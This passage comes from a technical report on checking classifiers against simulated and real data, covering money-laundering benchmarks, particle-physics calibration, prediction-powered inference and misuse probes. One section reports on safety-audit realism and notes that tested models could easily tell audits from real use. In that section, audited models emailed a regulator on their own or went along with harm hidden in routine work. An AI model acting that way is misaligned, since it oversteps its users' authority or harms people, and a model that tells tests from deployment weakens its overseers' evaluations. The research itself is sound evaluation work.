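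### The order and the level on bank alerts

Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, provide a similar comparison in AUC. Their dataset, SynthAML, imitates 20,000 money-laundering alerts at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, along with more than 16 million transactions. The classifiers had to predict whether bank staff reported an alert to the authorities or dismissed it. The researchers trained six methods on alerts from 2020 and tested them on alerts from 2021:

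| Method | Synthetic to synthetic | Synthetic to real | Real to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| LightGBM | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.756 |
| Random forest | 0.626 | 0.589 | 0.750 |
| Neural network | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.665 |
| Support vector machine | 0.563 | 0.549 | 0.676 |
| Decision tree | 0.520 | 0.523 | 0.564 |

The first two columns rank the methods in the same order, and Jensen and colleagues conclude that performance on SynthAML can transfer to the real world. But a bank would train its classifier on its own real alerts, so the relevant comparison for a bank is between the first column and the last. Those columns agree on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of methods. The other three pairs differ by no more than about 0.01 in AUC on real data, so a bank that chose a method by its synthetic AUC would have lost very little performance.

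The AUC values themselves transferred less well. A bank that saw 0.64 on synthetic data might conclude that no method was worth using, although three methods reached about 0.75 on real alerts. The synthetic data had probably lost some of the patterns that distinguish reported alerts from dismissed ones.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the generator on all the alerts, including those from 2021 that they used for testing. This could make the synthetic data look more useful than they would be for predicting later alerts.

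SynthAML would probably fail a two-sample test against the real data. Real customers often move round sums such as 500 kroner, which produces spikes in the distribution of amounts, and the generator smoothed out most of these spikes. It also produced too many cash transactions. The methods still ranked in the same order on the synthetic data as on the real data, so failing a two-sample test is not enough reason to stop using a simulation to choose between classifiers.

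Whether a simulation ranks classifiers in the same order as real data also depends on which classifiers are compared. Almost any simulation can distinguish a decision tree with an AUC of 0.56 from LightGBM at 0.76. The three best methods on real alerts have AUCs within 0.01 of each other, and the simulation ranked them in the wrong order. An evaluator should therefore check the ranking on classifiers that are about as close in performance as the ones they are choosing between.

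### Realism scores

For text, an evaluator can ask a language model or a person which of two examples looks more real. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated safety audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the environment for the model under test. They showed a copy of the tested model an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the audit.

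A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the model couldn't distinguish simulated data from real data. This comparison is close to a two-sample test, and a win rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a discriminator with an AUC of 0.90.

To make the audits more realistic, the auditor wrote four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticised each version, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy picked the version that looked most like real use. The win rates rose for all four models:

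| Model tested | Ordinary audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the refined audits were therefore easy to recognise. The gain may also be partly specific to the judge, since copies of the same model criticised and selected the actions and then judged the final transcripts. The main comparison used only 20 real transcripts, so it covers a small part of what people do with these models.

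In a separate experiment on coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside real coding software, so that its system prompt and tool descriptions matched those in deployment. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 per cent, but the other models' win rates stayed at 3 per cent or less.

The refined audits followed their instructions less closely. The drop was largest for GPT-5.5, which took the audit's purpose into account in only 9 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. An evaluator who optimises simulated misuse requests for realism could have the same problem, because the easiest way to make a request look ordinary is to remove the misuse.

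Refinement also reduced the concerning behaviour that audits found in GPT-5.5 and increased it in the other three models. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after the scenario gave it clear evidence of wrongdoing and nobody to contact. The refined audits did not create that situation. In them, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. The behaviour a classifier has to detect would therefore depend on which kind of audit the test transcripts came from. The study doesn't measure how often the models behave badly in real use, so it can't show which kind of audit predicts that better.

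Research on medical data gives a reason to doubt that more realistic synthetic data is always more useful. In a 2026 paper in *European Radiology*, García-Hidalgo and colleagues studied radiomics, which turns medical scans into tables of measurements, across 50 public datasets. They examined whether quality metrics for synthetic data correlated with how much the data improved models under simulated external validation, a stand-in for testing at another clinical site. According to OC Academy's summary of the paper, *synthetic radiomics data validation flaws*, the correlations disappeared among datasets from a single generator.

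This is an example of the ecological fallacy, in which a pattern between groups does not hold within them. Suppose generator A's datasets have high quality scores and improve a classifier, while generator B's have low scores and do not improve it. The scores then predict the benefit across the two generators. But a hospital that has already chosen A may gain nothing by keeping only A's highest-scoring dataset.

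The radiomics study concerns training data, so it is only indirect evidence about test sets. Vela and Pellicer's results, also on training data, support the same conclusion. They measured similarity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the real and synthetic data. The average was 0.34 for Kitsune, 0.38 for CICIDS2017 and 0.41 for UNSW-NB15. Kitsune's synthetic data were the most similar to the real data by this measure, but produced the worst detector. This may be partly because the statistic is calculated for each feature separately, so it does not capture errors in how features combine.

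### Varying the generator's settings

An evaluator with no real data can still find out how much the simulated AUC depends on choices made in the generator. Suppose the evaluator believes that the positives' mean is between 1.5 and 2.5 above the negatives' mean, and that the positives' standard deviation is between 1 and 2. If the negatives' standard deviation is 1, the two-normal formula gives these AUCs:

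| Gap between means | Positives' SD 1 | Positives' SD 1.5 | Positives' SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The evaluator should report an AUC range of 0.75 to 0.96 instead of choosing one cell. The evaluator should also vary the settings together, because changing one at a time from a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 would give a lowest AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.75.

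Real data can narrow the range. In the earlier example of a hospital with 25 patients in each group, the estimated gap was 1.81 with a standard error of 0.28. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 1.26 to 2.36, which gives AUCs from 0.81 to 0.95. An evaluator can also drop any settings whose output clearly fails a two-sample test on features that matter to the task.

For a language model, the settings include the prompt, the model, the templates and the share of subtle cases. The prompt deserves particular attention because the AUCs of Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes depended mostly on the choice of system prompts.

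Evaluators can also remove whole components of a generator. Khanal and Narayan (2026), in *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection*, built a generator of software logs that first infers a program's possible states and the transitions between them. Without this component, the share of valid transitions in the synthetic logs fell from 0.985 to 0.714. When the logs were used as extra training data for a rare-event detector, the detector's area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.511 to 0.341. In a generator of test data, an effect this large would mean that the test result depends heavily on getting that component right.

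The range covers only the settings the evaluator tried, so it is not a confidence interval. If every version of a generator leaves out honest customers who are travelling, the whole range may be too high. An evaluator who is choosing between classifiers should also check whether the same one performs best under every setting, because a winner that changes with the prompt is a poor basis for the choice.

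### An order for the checks

The checks need increasing amounts of real data, so it makes sense to begin with the cheapest:

1. Vary the generator's settings and record the range of AUCs. If the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, no single simulated AUC can settle the decision.
2. Run the two-sample test on the negatives, then on the positives if there are enough real ones. Read the examples that the discriminator recognises most confidently, repair the generator and repeat. Realism scores can help to find faults at this stage.
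3. Take a classifier trained on real data, or the one already in use, and compare its AUC on simulated and real examples, with an interval for each.
4. If the purpose is to choose between classifiers, compare their order on simulated and real examples, including some that perform about equally well.

Steps 3 and 4 need real examples that were not used in step 2. If an evaluator adjusts a generator until it matches a sample, that match is weak evidence that the generator will match new data. An evaluator with no real positives can complete only step 1 and the first half of step 2, and should report the AUC as a range that depends on the assumed positives.

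## Correcting simulated estimates with a few real labels

An evaluator who has some real data can often correct a simulated result instead of building a better simulation. The easiest correction changes how much each simulated example counts. Other corrections use labeled real cases, so the evaluator has to decide which cases to label and how far the result applies beyond them.

### Reweighting simulated examples

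Importance weighting weights each simulated example by a density ratio, which is how common that kind of example is in deployment divided by how common it is in the simulation. If honest customers abroad make up 5 per cent of the simulated negatives and 20 per cent of the real ones, each simulated customer abroad gets a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4. Every other simulated negative gets a weight of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

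The weighted AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in the right order, with each pair counted in proportion to the product of its two weights:

weighted AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ c(i, j) / (Σᵢ wᵢ × Σⱼ vⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of positive i and vⱼ the weight of negative j. The term c(i, j) is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. In the toy test set with three positives and four negatives, giving the negative that scored 0.8 a weight of 4 lowers the AUC from 0.83 to 0.62.

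With many features, the evaluator can't count kinds of case by hand, but can get the ratio from the discriminator used in a two-sample test. Weighting each class separately requires real positives. An evaluator with only unlabelled deployment data can use one set of weights for both classes, but this assumes that the simulation labels every input as a human reviewer would.

Unequal weights make the result noisier. The effective sample size measures the loss:

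effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a company tests a second-stage classifier, which sees only the conversations that a first classifier flagged. The simulation has 900 ordinary negatives and 100 hard ones, but in deployment 91 per cent of the negatives that reach the second stage are hard. To match that mix, each ordinary negative gets a weight of 0.1 and each hard one a weight of 9.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 8,290, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 8,290, or about 121. If the classifier's AUC is 0.99 against ordinary negatives and 0.65 against hard ones, weighting lowers the overall AUC from 0.96 to 0.68, and nearly all the evidence for the new figure comes from the 100 hard negatives. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about reweighting real test data, where the estimate depends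 more on a few heavily weighted points as the shift grows.

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that the simulation lacks. If the simulation contains no travellers, there are no traveller examples to weight more heavily. The effective sample size does not reveal this gap, because the remaining examples may all have weights near 1. The evaluator has to find it by reading real cases.

The evaluator should remove artefacts from the simulated data before estimating the ratio. If every simulated income contains a comma and no real one does, the discriminator can identify every simulated example by the comma, and the weights all fall close to zero. The remaining differences between the weights are then mostly noise.

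### Control samples in particle physics

Particle physicists use real collisions to correct classifiers they have tested on simulated ones. The ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider records sprays of particles called jets. Physicists want to know which jets came from a bottom quark (b-jets), partly because Higgs bosons can decay into bottom quarks. The experiment's current classifier, GN2, identifies b-jets using signs such as particle tracks that start a short distance from the collision point.

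Simulated jets come with labels and real ones do not. To obtain real jets with known labels, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, relied on top quarks, which almost always decay into a bottom quark and a W boson. The W boson can decay into an electron or a muon, which is a heavier relative of the electron. The measurement had four main steps:

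1. Select collisions with exactly one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. Most of these come from a pair of top quarks, which should produce two b-jets.
2. Match each jet with the electron or the muon, and calculate the combined mass of each pair. If both came from the same top quark, this mass is rarely above about 150 GeV (a unit physicists use for mass, energy and momentum).
3. Sort the collisions by whether each mass is below 175 GeV. When both are below, both jets are b-jets about 58 per cent of the time. The other collisions contain more jets of other kinds, which helps in estimating how many contaminate the main sample.
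4. Fit the mixture of jets and GN2's performance on b-jets at the same time, then divide the measured performance by the simulated performance.

The selection does not use GN2's scores, so b-jets that GN2 misses stay in the sample. This makes it a control sample, and physicists can select jets without the scores because they know how top quarks decay.

The resulting data-to-simulation ratios were between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and the range of GN2 scores. Analysts multiply simulated results by these ratios. If GN2 identifies 65 per cent of simulated b-jets at some threshold and the ratio is 0.976, the corrected TPR is 63 per cent.

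A companion paper from ATLAS, *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026), also measured how often GN2 mistakes charm-quark jets for b-jets. It used collisions in which one of the W bosons decays into quarks, because about a third of W bosons produce a charm quark. These are the ratios for GN2's highest range of scores, with the relative uncertainty of each:

| Jet momentum (GeV) | Ratio for b-jets | Ratio for charm jets |
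|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 0.92 (8.5%) | 1.34 (17%) |
| 40–60 | 0.94 (4.6%) | 1.23 (17%) |
| 60–140 | 0.98 (1.7%) | 1.07 (12%) |
| 140–250 | 0.96 (1.7%) | 1.74 (32%) |

The simulation slightly overstated the classifier's performance on b-jets, and probably on charm jets too. All four charm ratios are above 1, though each, even the 1.74, is less than two standard errors above it. The evidence is clearer for jets from lighter particles. For these, the ATLAS Collaboration's two-lepton measurement used ratios between 1.3 and 1.5 in most ranges, so the simulated FPR was about a quarter to a third too low. A simulation can therefore be accurate to within a few per cent on the TPR but much less accurate on the FPR.

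Simulation still ranked two classifiers correctly in one comparison. In simulation, GN2 has about half its predecessor's FPR for light jets and about a third for charm jets, at the same TPR. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) reports similar improvements in real collisions, where GN2's FPR at one threshold was lower by a factor of 1.8 for light jets and 3.5 for charm jets.

A ratio at one threshold is not enough to correct an AUC, which covers all thresholds. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (2024), about another experiment at the same collider, describes correcting the simulation either at chosen thresholds or across the whole distribution of scores. After the correction, the simulation agreed better with real data and the classifier looked somewhat worse. ATLAS has also tried a method that doesn't use score ranges. *A continuous calibration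 of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) describes how it moves each simulated score so that the whole distribution matches the real one.

The main assumption is that a ratio measured on one source of jets applies to others. Analysts measure it on jets from top quarks and then use it for jets from Higgs bosons. The two ATLAS measurements of b-jets agreed well, but both used top quarks, so their agreement does not test this assumption. The ratios also depend partly on simulation, because the fit uses simulated distributions. Replacing one program for simulating jets with another changed some b-jet ratios by up to 26 per cent.

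Disputed payments give a bank something like a control sample. Customers identify these payments as likely fraud without using the bank's classifier, so the bank can measure how many disputed frauds the classifier would have caught. It would have to assume that the same ratio holds for frauds that customers don't notice. An AI company would find it harder to get such a sample, because no law of nature determines which conversations are misuse. It might use cases reported by outside investigators, but the misuse that is easiest to investigate may also be the easiest to classify.

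### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Many companies have plenty of real conversations but few labels. A language model can label all the conversations cheaply, with some errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the model's average error on a small sample that people have also labelled, and subtracts it from the estimate based on the model's labels.

If a model labels 8 per cent of 100,000 conversations as misuse, and overstates misuse by 3 percentage points on a sample that people have checked, the corrected estimate is 5 per cent. In general,

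estimate = λ × (mean machine label, unlabelled cases) + mean of (human label − λ × machine label), labelled cases

where λ is a weight that controls how much the machine labels count. In the example, λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. The choice of λ affects only the precision, but it can matter a lot when positives are rare.

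Suppose people checked 1,000 of the conversations, with these results:

| | Human: misuse | Human: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: misuse | 40 | 40 |
| Machine: harmless | 10 | 910 |

The human labels alone give an estimate of 5 per cent with a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. With λ = 1, the standard error is 0.71, so the 100,000 machine labels do not make the estimate more precise. The correction is as noisy as the original estimate because the machine labels differ from the reviewers' labels on 50 conversations, which is also the number of misuse cases.

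The best λ is approximately the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels. Here it is 0.49, which lowers the standard error to 0.55 points, about what 1,580 human-labelled conversations would give on their own. If the machine labels were uncorrelated with the human labels, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, which in that case reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas.

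In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of PPI on real evaluations. They estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using each classifier's own confidence in place of machine labels. PPI made the estimates as precise as if they had used about 50 per cent more human labels. For comparisons between chatbots, with GPT-4o mini predicting which of two answers a person would prefer, the gain was 20 to 25 per cent. In a third test, on predictions about proteins, fixing λ at 1 gave worse results than human labels alone, while choosing the best λ gave a gain of about 50 per cent. These savings are useful, but human labels are still needed.

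Boyeau and colleagues call the machine labels synthetic data, but the photographs and questions to the chatbots were real. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. If the model instead labelled 20 per cent of a set of simulated conversations as misuse, subtracting the 3 points measured on real conversations would give 17 per cent, when the true figure is 5. The same error arises if people label only conversations that someone has reported. Boyeau and colleagues say that the statistical guarantee no longer holds when the labelled sample is unrepresentative, and they derive a separate version for covariate shift.

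The intervals can also be too narrow when the evaluator fits the machine labeller to the data instead of using an existing one. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) with 200 labelled cases, 95 per cent intervals from an unadjusted version of this approach contained the true value 87 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for two adjusted versions and 95 per cent for intervals from the labelled cases alone. A likely reason is that a labeller fitted to the labelled cases makes fewer errors on them than on new ones, so the evaluator should fit it on other cases.

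Basic PPI corrects an average over cases. A TPR is the share of conversations that are both misuse and flagged, divided by the share that are misuse, so an evaluator can correct both shares and then divide. An AUC is an average over pairs of cases, so it needs a more general method. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends PPI to more measures, and one of its examples is detecting problematic comments.

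### Test sets generated from a small real sample

Another use for a small labelled sample is to fit a generator to it and test the classifier on the output. In 3S testing, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues train a CTGAN on the real test set, generate extra records for a group with few real ones, and measure the classifier's performance on those. The classifier is trained only on real data, so it can't have learned the generator's mistakes, as it can in a circular test.

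The generator can reduce noise in estimates for small groups by using patterns learned from larger groups, although it adds no new information about the world. Suppose a test set has eight elderly patients from one ethnic minority. One unusual patient can change the classifier's measured accuracy for this group by 12.5 percentage points. A generator can learn how the disease relates to blood tests from hundreds of other patients, and use the eight only to learn how their group differs. This helps if the relation is similar across groups, but can mislead if the disease behaves differently in the minority.

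On five medical and financial datasets, 3S generally gave better estimates of accuracy for small groups than the real test records did. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, its average error was 11.9, compared with 20.3 for the real records. Van Breugel and colleagues also trained several generators and used the spread of the resulting estimates to form intervals. These contained the true value more often than bootstrap intervals did, but all the generators learned from the same records, so they could share an error.

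Van Breugel and colleagues also tried to predict how classifiers would perform in another country, using American cancer records and limited information about British patients, such as the distribution of ages. Their generator produced patients with the British distribution of those features and filled in the rest from the American patterns. On average over seven classifiers, the estimated performance was wrong by 0.023. Estimates from the unadjusted American records were wrong by 0.258, and those from a method based on importance weighting were wrong by 0.215, although that method used complete unlabelled British records. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the weighting method did poorly because it relies on the classifiers' predicted probabilities, which may not suit the types of classifier common for tables. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against importance weighting in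 general.

The 3S method assumes that, among patients with the same known features, everything else is the same in both countries. If British doctors diagnosed the same cancers later, the generated patients would be wrong. The researchers also warn that the method can fail when there are very few real samples.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, wanted a guarantee instead of a single estimate. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells around the real test examples and sort the synthetic examples into these cells. They prove that, with high probability,

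true error ≥ (√(F − ε − B + D) − √D)²

F is the classifier's average error on the synthetic examples. ε measures how much its errors differ between synthetic and real examples in the same cell. B accounts for chance variation in the real sample. D shrinks as the synthetic set grows, so with a very large set the bound is F − ε − B. The algorithm generates many examples and keeps the ones that make the bound as high as possible.

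The proof also shows that F − ε can never exceed the error on the real examples, weighted by the share of synthetic examples in each cell. If the classifier gets every real example right, the bound is zero, however badly it does on the synthetic ones. The synthetic data mostly supply weights for the real examples, so the method resembles importance weighting.

In the main experiments, the bound was close to the true error. However, Hoang Thanh and colleagues had fitted the generator to the large dataset from which they calculated the true error, and an evaluator with few labels would not have that dataset. A further experiment varied the generator's training data. These are the results for a neural network that predicts which bank customers will open a deposit account, with a true error of 0.105:

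| Data used to fit the generator | Error on synthetic data | Lower bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
| Large dataset used for the true error | 0.141 | 0.095 |
| Classifier's training data | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| Small dataset | 0.465 | 0.083 |

With a generator fitted to the small dataset, the error on synthetic data was more than four times too high. The bound still held, because ε grows when synthetic and real examples differ.

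The theorem assumes a random real sample, but customers who opened an account made up 40 per cent of the test samples in most of these experiments and only 12 per cent of the bank's customers. This made the comparison with the bootstrap less informative, because an evaluator who knew the true share could have reweighted the sample. The bound also depends on settings the user chooses, and some settings gave a "lower bound" above the true error.

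A lower bound on error gives the minimum error a classifier will have, but an operator usually wants to know that the classifier is good enough, which requires an upper bound. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no calculable upper bound. Their guarantee also concerns the error rate rather than the AUC. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.01 per cent, even though it misses every case of misuse.

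### Auditing unflagged cases

Once a classifier is in use, reviewers check what it flags, which reveals its precision. Measuring its TPR, often called recall in audits, also requires looking for positives among the cases it did not flag.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 600 are misuse. They then read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random and find two more cases. At that rate, the 999,000 unflagged conversations contain about 200 cases, so the classifier caught an estimated 600 of 800, a TPR of 75 per cent.

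This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two conversations. The exact 95 per cent interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to between 24 and 720 missed cases and a TPR between 45 and 96 per cent. Even if the reviewers had found nothing, the upper limit by the rule of three would be about 300 missed cases, and the TPR could be as low as 67 per cent. To show that the TPR is above 90 per cent, they would need to read about 45,000 unflagged conversations without finding any misuse.

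Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where the classifier's scores are high. Most missed cases probably scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 180 of the 200 are among the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and 20 are among the other 990,000. The reviewers could proceed as follows:

1. Read 3,000 conversations from the high-scoring group and 7,000 from the rest, choosing at random within each group.
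2. Count each case found in the high-scoring group as 3, because the reviewers read one in three, and each case found in the rest as about 141.
3. Add the counts to estimate the number of missed cases.

They would expect to find about 60 cases in the high-scoring group, which gives the correct estimate of 180 for that group. With the same 10,000 labels, the standard error of the total number missed falls from about 141 under simple random sampling to about 56.

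Labels from the high-scoring group alone would show that the classifier missed at least about 140 cases, which lowers the upper end of the interval for the TPR from 96 to about 81 per cent. The lower end would hardly move, because the reviewers would probably find no misuse in the 7,000 conversations sampled from the other 990,000, and that result is consistent with more than 400 missed cases. Raising the lower end requires either more labels from those 990,000 conversations or an assumption about how quickly misuse becomes rarer as scores fall.

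Sampling by score can also make the estimate less precise. If the classifier gave most of the missed cases low scores, with only 20 in the high-scoring group and 180 in the rest, the standard error would be about 160, larger than with simple random sampling. This could happen if misusers found a disguise the classifier doesn't recognise at all. Reviewers should therefore always sample some low-scoring conversations, since a conversation with no chance of selection can't contribute to the estimate.

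More elaborate designs give each case its own chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) uses survey data to estimate how common diabetes is, combining unequal chances of selection with machine predictions. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes related methods in which the decision to label each case depends on the cases before it.

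An audit can also provide an AUC for deployment if the sampling weights are used in the weighted formula. In the simple random audit, the 600 flagged positives each have a weight of 1 and the two missed ones each have a weight of about 100, so the 602 positives have an effective sample size of only about 31. The AUC is about 0.998 if the two missed cases outscore 99 per cent of negatives, but about 0.875 if they outscore only half.

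Reviewers' mistakes matter more when positives are this rare. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 5,000 as misuse, they will report two cases in 10,000 even if the classifier missed nothing. A second reviewer can easily check every reported case. Misuse that the first reviewer overlooks is harder to correct for, because someone has to reread the other 9,998 conversations, or at least a random sample of them, to find it.

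## How misuse and risk classifiers perform outside their test data

Classifiers of AI misuse and risk also do worse outside their test data, but evaluators can measure this decline much better on harmless inputs than on harmful ones. An AI company handles a huge number of harmless conversations, so it can estimate a classifier's false positive rate by running it on live traffic and counting the flags. Confirmed misuse is rare, so the company usually estimates the true positive rate (TPR) from attacks written by experts, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) or language models.

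A published result may measure the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR) on different populations. For example, a company might report an FPR of 0.05 per cent on live traffic and a TPR of 90 per cent on attacks written by experts. If real misusers write differently from the experts, the TPR may be wrong even though the FPR is still right. Artefacts can also inflate an AUC that compares written attacks with live traffic, because the classifier can separate the two classes by differences between their sources that have nothing to do with misuse.

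### High-stakes probes on outside datasets

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 examples generated by GPT-4o and tested them on both simulated and outside data. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out examples from the same generator and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets. The share of positive-negative pairs that the probes ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from less than 1 per cent to 8.4 per cent. Fomin found a similar rise in leave-one-dataset-out tests on malicious prompts.

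The difference is larger at a low FPR. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.99 would mean a TPR of 83 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent. At that FPR, the best probe's TPR on the outside datasets was 43 per cent. A language model prompted for the same task reached 55 per cent but used far more compute.

McKenzie and colleagues also measured how much each dataset differed from the generated examples. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between word frequencies, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. They also labelled a small sample of each dataset themselves:

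| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Divergence from training data | Reviewers' agreement with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out generated examples | 99 | 0.02 | – |
| Aya Redteaming (harmful prompts) | 23 | 0.82 | 75% |
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 785 | 1.76 | 93% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (chatbot conversations) | 276 | 1.77 | 89% |
| Mental Health (social media posts) | 170 | 1.81 | 92% |
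| ToolACE (software tools, synthetic) | 804 | 2.11 | 87% |
| MTS Dialog (doctors and patients) | 328 | 2.50 | 84% |

ToolACE is the only synthetic dataset of the six, but its vocabulary differs more from that of GPT-4o's examples than the vocabularies of four of the five natural datasets do. A second synthetic dataset can therefore be a demanding test if someone else made it for another purpose.

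Divergence from the training data predicted performance poorly in the two cases for which McKenzie and colleagues discuss the AUC. Aya's vocabulary is the closest to the training data, but the AUC was lower on Aya (0.90) than on Anthropic HH-RLHF (0.95). Aya's labels are also the least certain. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 58 per cent of its prompts, partly because many require knowledge of a particular culture. Aya's lower AUC may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as high-stakes.

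Other errors had more specific causes. On the Mental Health posts, the probes often flagged very short remarks with no context, such as "What's the schedule?". On ToolACE, they missed conversations that were high-stakes only because of where the AI system was running. For example, a request for a share price is routine for most chatbots but high-stakes for one that supplies live data to a trading company. A generator that writes isolated messages is unlikely to produce many such cases.

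The probes learned more than vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words was 88.9 per cent accurate on the generated training data, which suggests that words alone separated the simulated classes fairly well. But on the outside datasets, a similar classifier did much worse than the probe.

### Why live traffic would probably be harder

The average of 0.916 is probably still too high for live traffic, because the outside datasets exclude ambiguous conversations (those whose stakes GPT-4o scored between 4 and 7 out of 10). If ambiguous conversations made up 30 per cent of each class in deployment, 51 per cent of pairs (one conversation from each class) would include at least one. If the probe's AUC on those pairs were only 0.75, its overall AUC would be 0.49 × 0.916 + 0.51 × 0.75, or about 0.83.

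Precision would fall too. With a true positive rate of 43 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 98 per cent of flags are correct on the balanced datasets, but only 30 per cent would be correct if 1 conversation in 100 were high-stakes.

Thresholds might not transfer either. On most of the outside datasets, conversations were high-stakes more often than the probes' scores implied. An operator who read a score of 0.5 as an even chance would miss more high-stakes conversations than expected.

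GPT-4o both wrote the training examples and labelled the outside datasets, so a probe could score higher by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes. The researchers checked this by labelling 20 examples from each dataset. They agreed with GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time and with each other 78 per cent. The labels therefore seem reasonable for conversations that GPT-4o classed as clear, but the check provides little evidence about the ambiguous ones that the researchers had already removed.

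One result depended heavily on the balanced classes. McKenzie and colleagues tested a two-stage system that sent a language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, treating these as the most uncertain. The median lies near the boundary between the classes when half the conversations are positive, but when almost all are negative it lies among ordinary conversations, and the system would send those to the language model instead. The researchers say they would not recommend this selection rule for a deployed system.

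### Adding a few real examples

A small amount of data from the target population recovered much of the lost performance. In a post on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples raised the mean AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97. The experiment covered only the four datasets that had separate examples to spare. Probes trained on both generated and real examples did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

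Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so even the smallest set contained 16 positives. For a rare kind of misuse, an AI company would find it much harder to collect 16 real positives. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, reviewers would need to read about 160,000 random conversations. They could save time by reading only the conversations with the highest scores, but they would then mostly find misuse that the classifier already recognises.

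### How many kinds of conversation a generator must cover

In a follow-up that reused four of these datasets, Checkervarty tested whether the probes or their synthetic training data caused the lower AUCs. Probes of the same type trained on examples from the evaluation datasets had a mean AUC of about 0.98 on all three tasks (high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following). The lower AUCs therefore came from the synthetic training data.

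Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 generated conversations and tracked how the AUC improved. Each conversation imitated the kind found in one of the evaluation datasets. For each dataset, Checkervarty compared three training sets: conversations of the matching kind, a mixture of all kinds, and the same mixture without the matching kind. The experiment also used real conversations in place of generated ones:

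| What the probe recognises | Mixed examples that equal one of the matching kind, generated / real | Share of the improvement that remains without the matching kind, generated / real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | about 1 / 1.5 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful replies | about 2 / 2.5 | 90% / 76% |
| Replies that follow instructions | about 5 / 4.7 | about 67% / 51% |

For high-stakes situations, a probe could learn nearly as much from other kinds of examples as from the matching kind. For instruction following, a probe needed about five mixed examples to learn as much as from one of the matching kind. The task had six kinds, so it would have needed about six mixed examples if training on one kind didn't help with the others.

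Each kind was about equally easy to learn in all three tasks. A probe typically achieved half of its possible improvement after 7 to 11 generated examples of the matching kind. Instruction following needed more data mainly because a generator had to cover more kinds separately. Reducing the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUC by up to 0.21 for instruction following and by a few hundredths for the other two tasks.

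Together, the generator, the probed model and the detail of the prompt explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how many examples a probe needed, while the task and dataset explained more than 40 per cent. A company that has missed an important kind of conversation is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by generating its data with a different language model.

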